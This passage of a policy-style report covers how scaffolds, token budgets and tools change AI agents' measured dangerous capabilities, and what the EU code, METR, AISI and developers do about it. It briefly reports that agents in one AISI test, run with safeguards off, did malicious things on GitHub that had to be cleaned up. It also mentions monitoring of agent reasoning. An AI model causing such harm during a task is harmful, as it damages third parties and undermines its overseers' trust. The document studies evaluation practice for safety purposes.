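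Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold, but on the harder tasks Opus gained more than Anthropic's two smaller models. The 28-point gap excludes runs that a software defect spoiled, and it falls to 14 points if those runs count as failures. The simplest scaffold also had a different web tool, which may explain part of the difference. The result is decent evidence that the gap needn't shrink as models improve, though its exact size remains uncertain.

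Other comparisons found almost no gap. METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, uses fairly plain scaffolds, and critics suspected that commercial coding tools would do much better. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested this with Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. When METR repeatedly resampled its results, Claude Code beat the plain scaffold in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat METR's own scaffold in only 14.5%. One reason may be that companies build these tools for use with a person. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help, although no user was present.

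*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, a 2026 conference paper, found that the scaffold changed a model's pass rate by at most 8 points. But it changed the number of tokens used per solved task by a factor of up to 40, so a wasteful scaffold could solve far fewer tasks under a tight token limit.

These findings are compatible. METR's plain scaffolds already let the model act, see the result and continue for millions of tokens, so more elaborate scaffolds added little. The large gains on ARC-AGI-3 came from giving models memory and tools that they lacked in the official test. Testers therefore need a scaffold that provides everything important, such as memory and tools, but probably don't need the most sophisticated one.

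A test's token budget can be too small. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) reports that the tokens an agent needs rise roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task takes thousands, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week's work takes billions. A fixed limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. One simulated cyberattack would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

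AISI also estimated how long a hacking task the best models complete 80% of the time. The estimate was about two hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task, and about 14 hours with 50 million. Newer models gained more from the larger budget, so a low limit also makes progress look slower than it is. Extra tokens helped most when agents could check their own work, for instance by running code, and helped little on a set of healthcare questions.

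*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that a model's score may stop rising because the test prevents further gains, even if the model hasn't reached its limit. For example, a scaffold that accepts the model's first answer gives it no chance to use the remaining tokens.

### What the EU code asks for

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies only to providers of the most advanced models, a group the European Commission describes as small. The underlying rules took effect in August 2025, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives August 2026 as the start of enforcement.

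The *Safety & Security Chapter*, available from the Future of Life Institute, states that it covers models and not AI systems, but in practice it requires companies to consider both. Their tests must at least match the elicitation skills of the people likely to misuse the model, and must also match the model's expected use, including "equivalent scaffolding and/or tool access". The code also lists the ability to "adaptively learn new tasks" as a possible source of large-scale risk.

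Companies must add a safety margin that allows for weak elicitation and for later improvements in capability. They must also update their risk report if new tools, more computation or new integrations materially change the risk. If a company deliberately changes its own model, it must finish updating the report before releasing the change. If an outsider's scaffold makes the update necessary, the company has a "reasonable amount of time" after learning of the scaffold to update the report. The most capable models generally need a new report every six months.

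These rules address most of the measurement problem, but the code doesn't specify the size of the margin. It also requires developers to match only those integrations by other companies that they know about, so a hobbyist's scaffold could go unnoticed until it caused trouble.

### What developers and evaluators do

Developers' own commitments can be vaguer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examines one company's promise to use prompt engineering, fine-tuning and "agentic tool usage" in its in-depth tests. The review gives the company 50% on this point because the company offers no evidence that its efforts would match an attacker's. The order of testing is another weakness. The company runs the in-depth tests only if preliminary ones can't rule out a dangerous ability, so a poor scaffold in the preliminary tests could lead it to clear a model too early.

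Some safeguards apply to the running system. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6 Astra describes monitoring complete agent runs, including the model's reasoning. This monitoring could reveal a dangerous use that the tests missed, but only where OpenAI can see the run.

METR treats its published figures as lower bounds. According to Starace, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its main study, and less on the others. That is a lot of work for one evaluator but may be little compared with the tuning thousands of users do after release.

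Under AISI's 2025 protocol, testers try better prompts, tools, repeated answers, scaffolds and teams of models. They also consider who might misuse the model, because a lone amateur and a well-funded group differ in skill and computing power. AISI now tests leading models at several token budgets and is trying to find where more tokens stop helping.

To find a model's maximum ability, AISI also runs some tests in which the model has internet access and the provider's cyber safeguards are switched off. These tests have risks. In one that AISI described in August 2026, agents carried out malicious activity on the software platform GitHub, and AISI had to help remove what they left behind.

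*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) warns that techniques for drawing out more dangerous abilities may be too sensitive to share. It also concludes that current tests can't rule out any given harmful capability.

### Two scores with two labels

ARC Prize faced a milder version of this problem when GPT-6 Astra scored much higher in one scaffold than in the other. It publishes both scores with separate labels because the scaffolds "answer different evaluation questions". The Standard harness measures how well a model does with the same minimal interface as other models, while the Provider Adapter measures how well it does with the memory features its developer designed.

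Safety testers could copy the labels, but they also need to know how much a determined user could get out of the model, which neither score measures. ARC Prize leaves out tools such as code execution by default. Its policy also limits each run to $10,000, although the published Astra runs cost more, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* shows only systems that cost less than that. Such a limit is sensible for a benchmark that rewards efficiency, but in a safety test it could hide an ability that a wealthy attacker would pay for.

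### Choosing what to test

| What to assess | Cost | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Bare model | Low | Abilities that need memory, tools or many attempts |
| Best available scaffold | High, in engineering and computation | Later scaffolds and the permissions of particular products |
| Deployed product | Moderate, but repeated for each product and update | What the same model can do in someone else's scaffold |
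| Margin for future scaffolds | Little testing, but possible delays for safe models | Gains larger than the margin |

Testing the bare model is a useful first step because a high score is enough to show danger, but a low score is much weaker evidence of safety. A developer can cite a model's poor handling of unfamiliar problems as evidence that it is safe only if the model still handles them poorly with memory, tools and a large budget.

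Assessors should judge dangerous abilities mainly by testing models with a strong scaffold. METR's results suggest that, at least for programming, they needn't copy every commercial product to do this. Computation may be the larger expense, and AISI is working on ways to predict the results of high-budget runs from cheaper ones.

Product tests, by contrast, check whether the safeguards and permissions work together in the system people use. If the product keeps notes or saves skills, testers should also examine copies that have been in use for some time.

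The margin covers whatever these tests miss. Suppose a developer considers a model dangerous if it can complete 50% of a set of hacking tasks, and expects later scaffolds to add up to 30 percentage points, about the gap that Pimpale and colleagues found. The developer should then restrict the model once it reaches 20%. But that margin would have been far too small for GPT-5.5 on ARC-AGI-3, where tools and a lasting record raised the model's score by much more. A margin is only reasonable if the model was already tested with both.

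The right size for the buffer also depends on what the developer can do after release. Davidson and colleagues think a company may need less of a buffer if it runs the model on its own servers, where it can watch for dangerous uses and restrict access. Once a company publishes the weights, it can't take them back when a better scaffold appears. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two recent open models matched the hacking ability of closed models released only four to seven months earlier. Open models therefore need a larger buffer than closed ones, even when they score somewhat lower.
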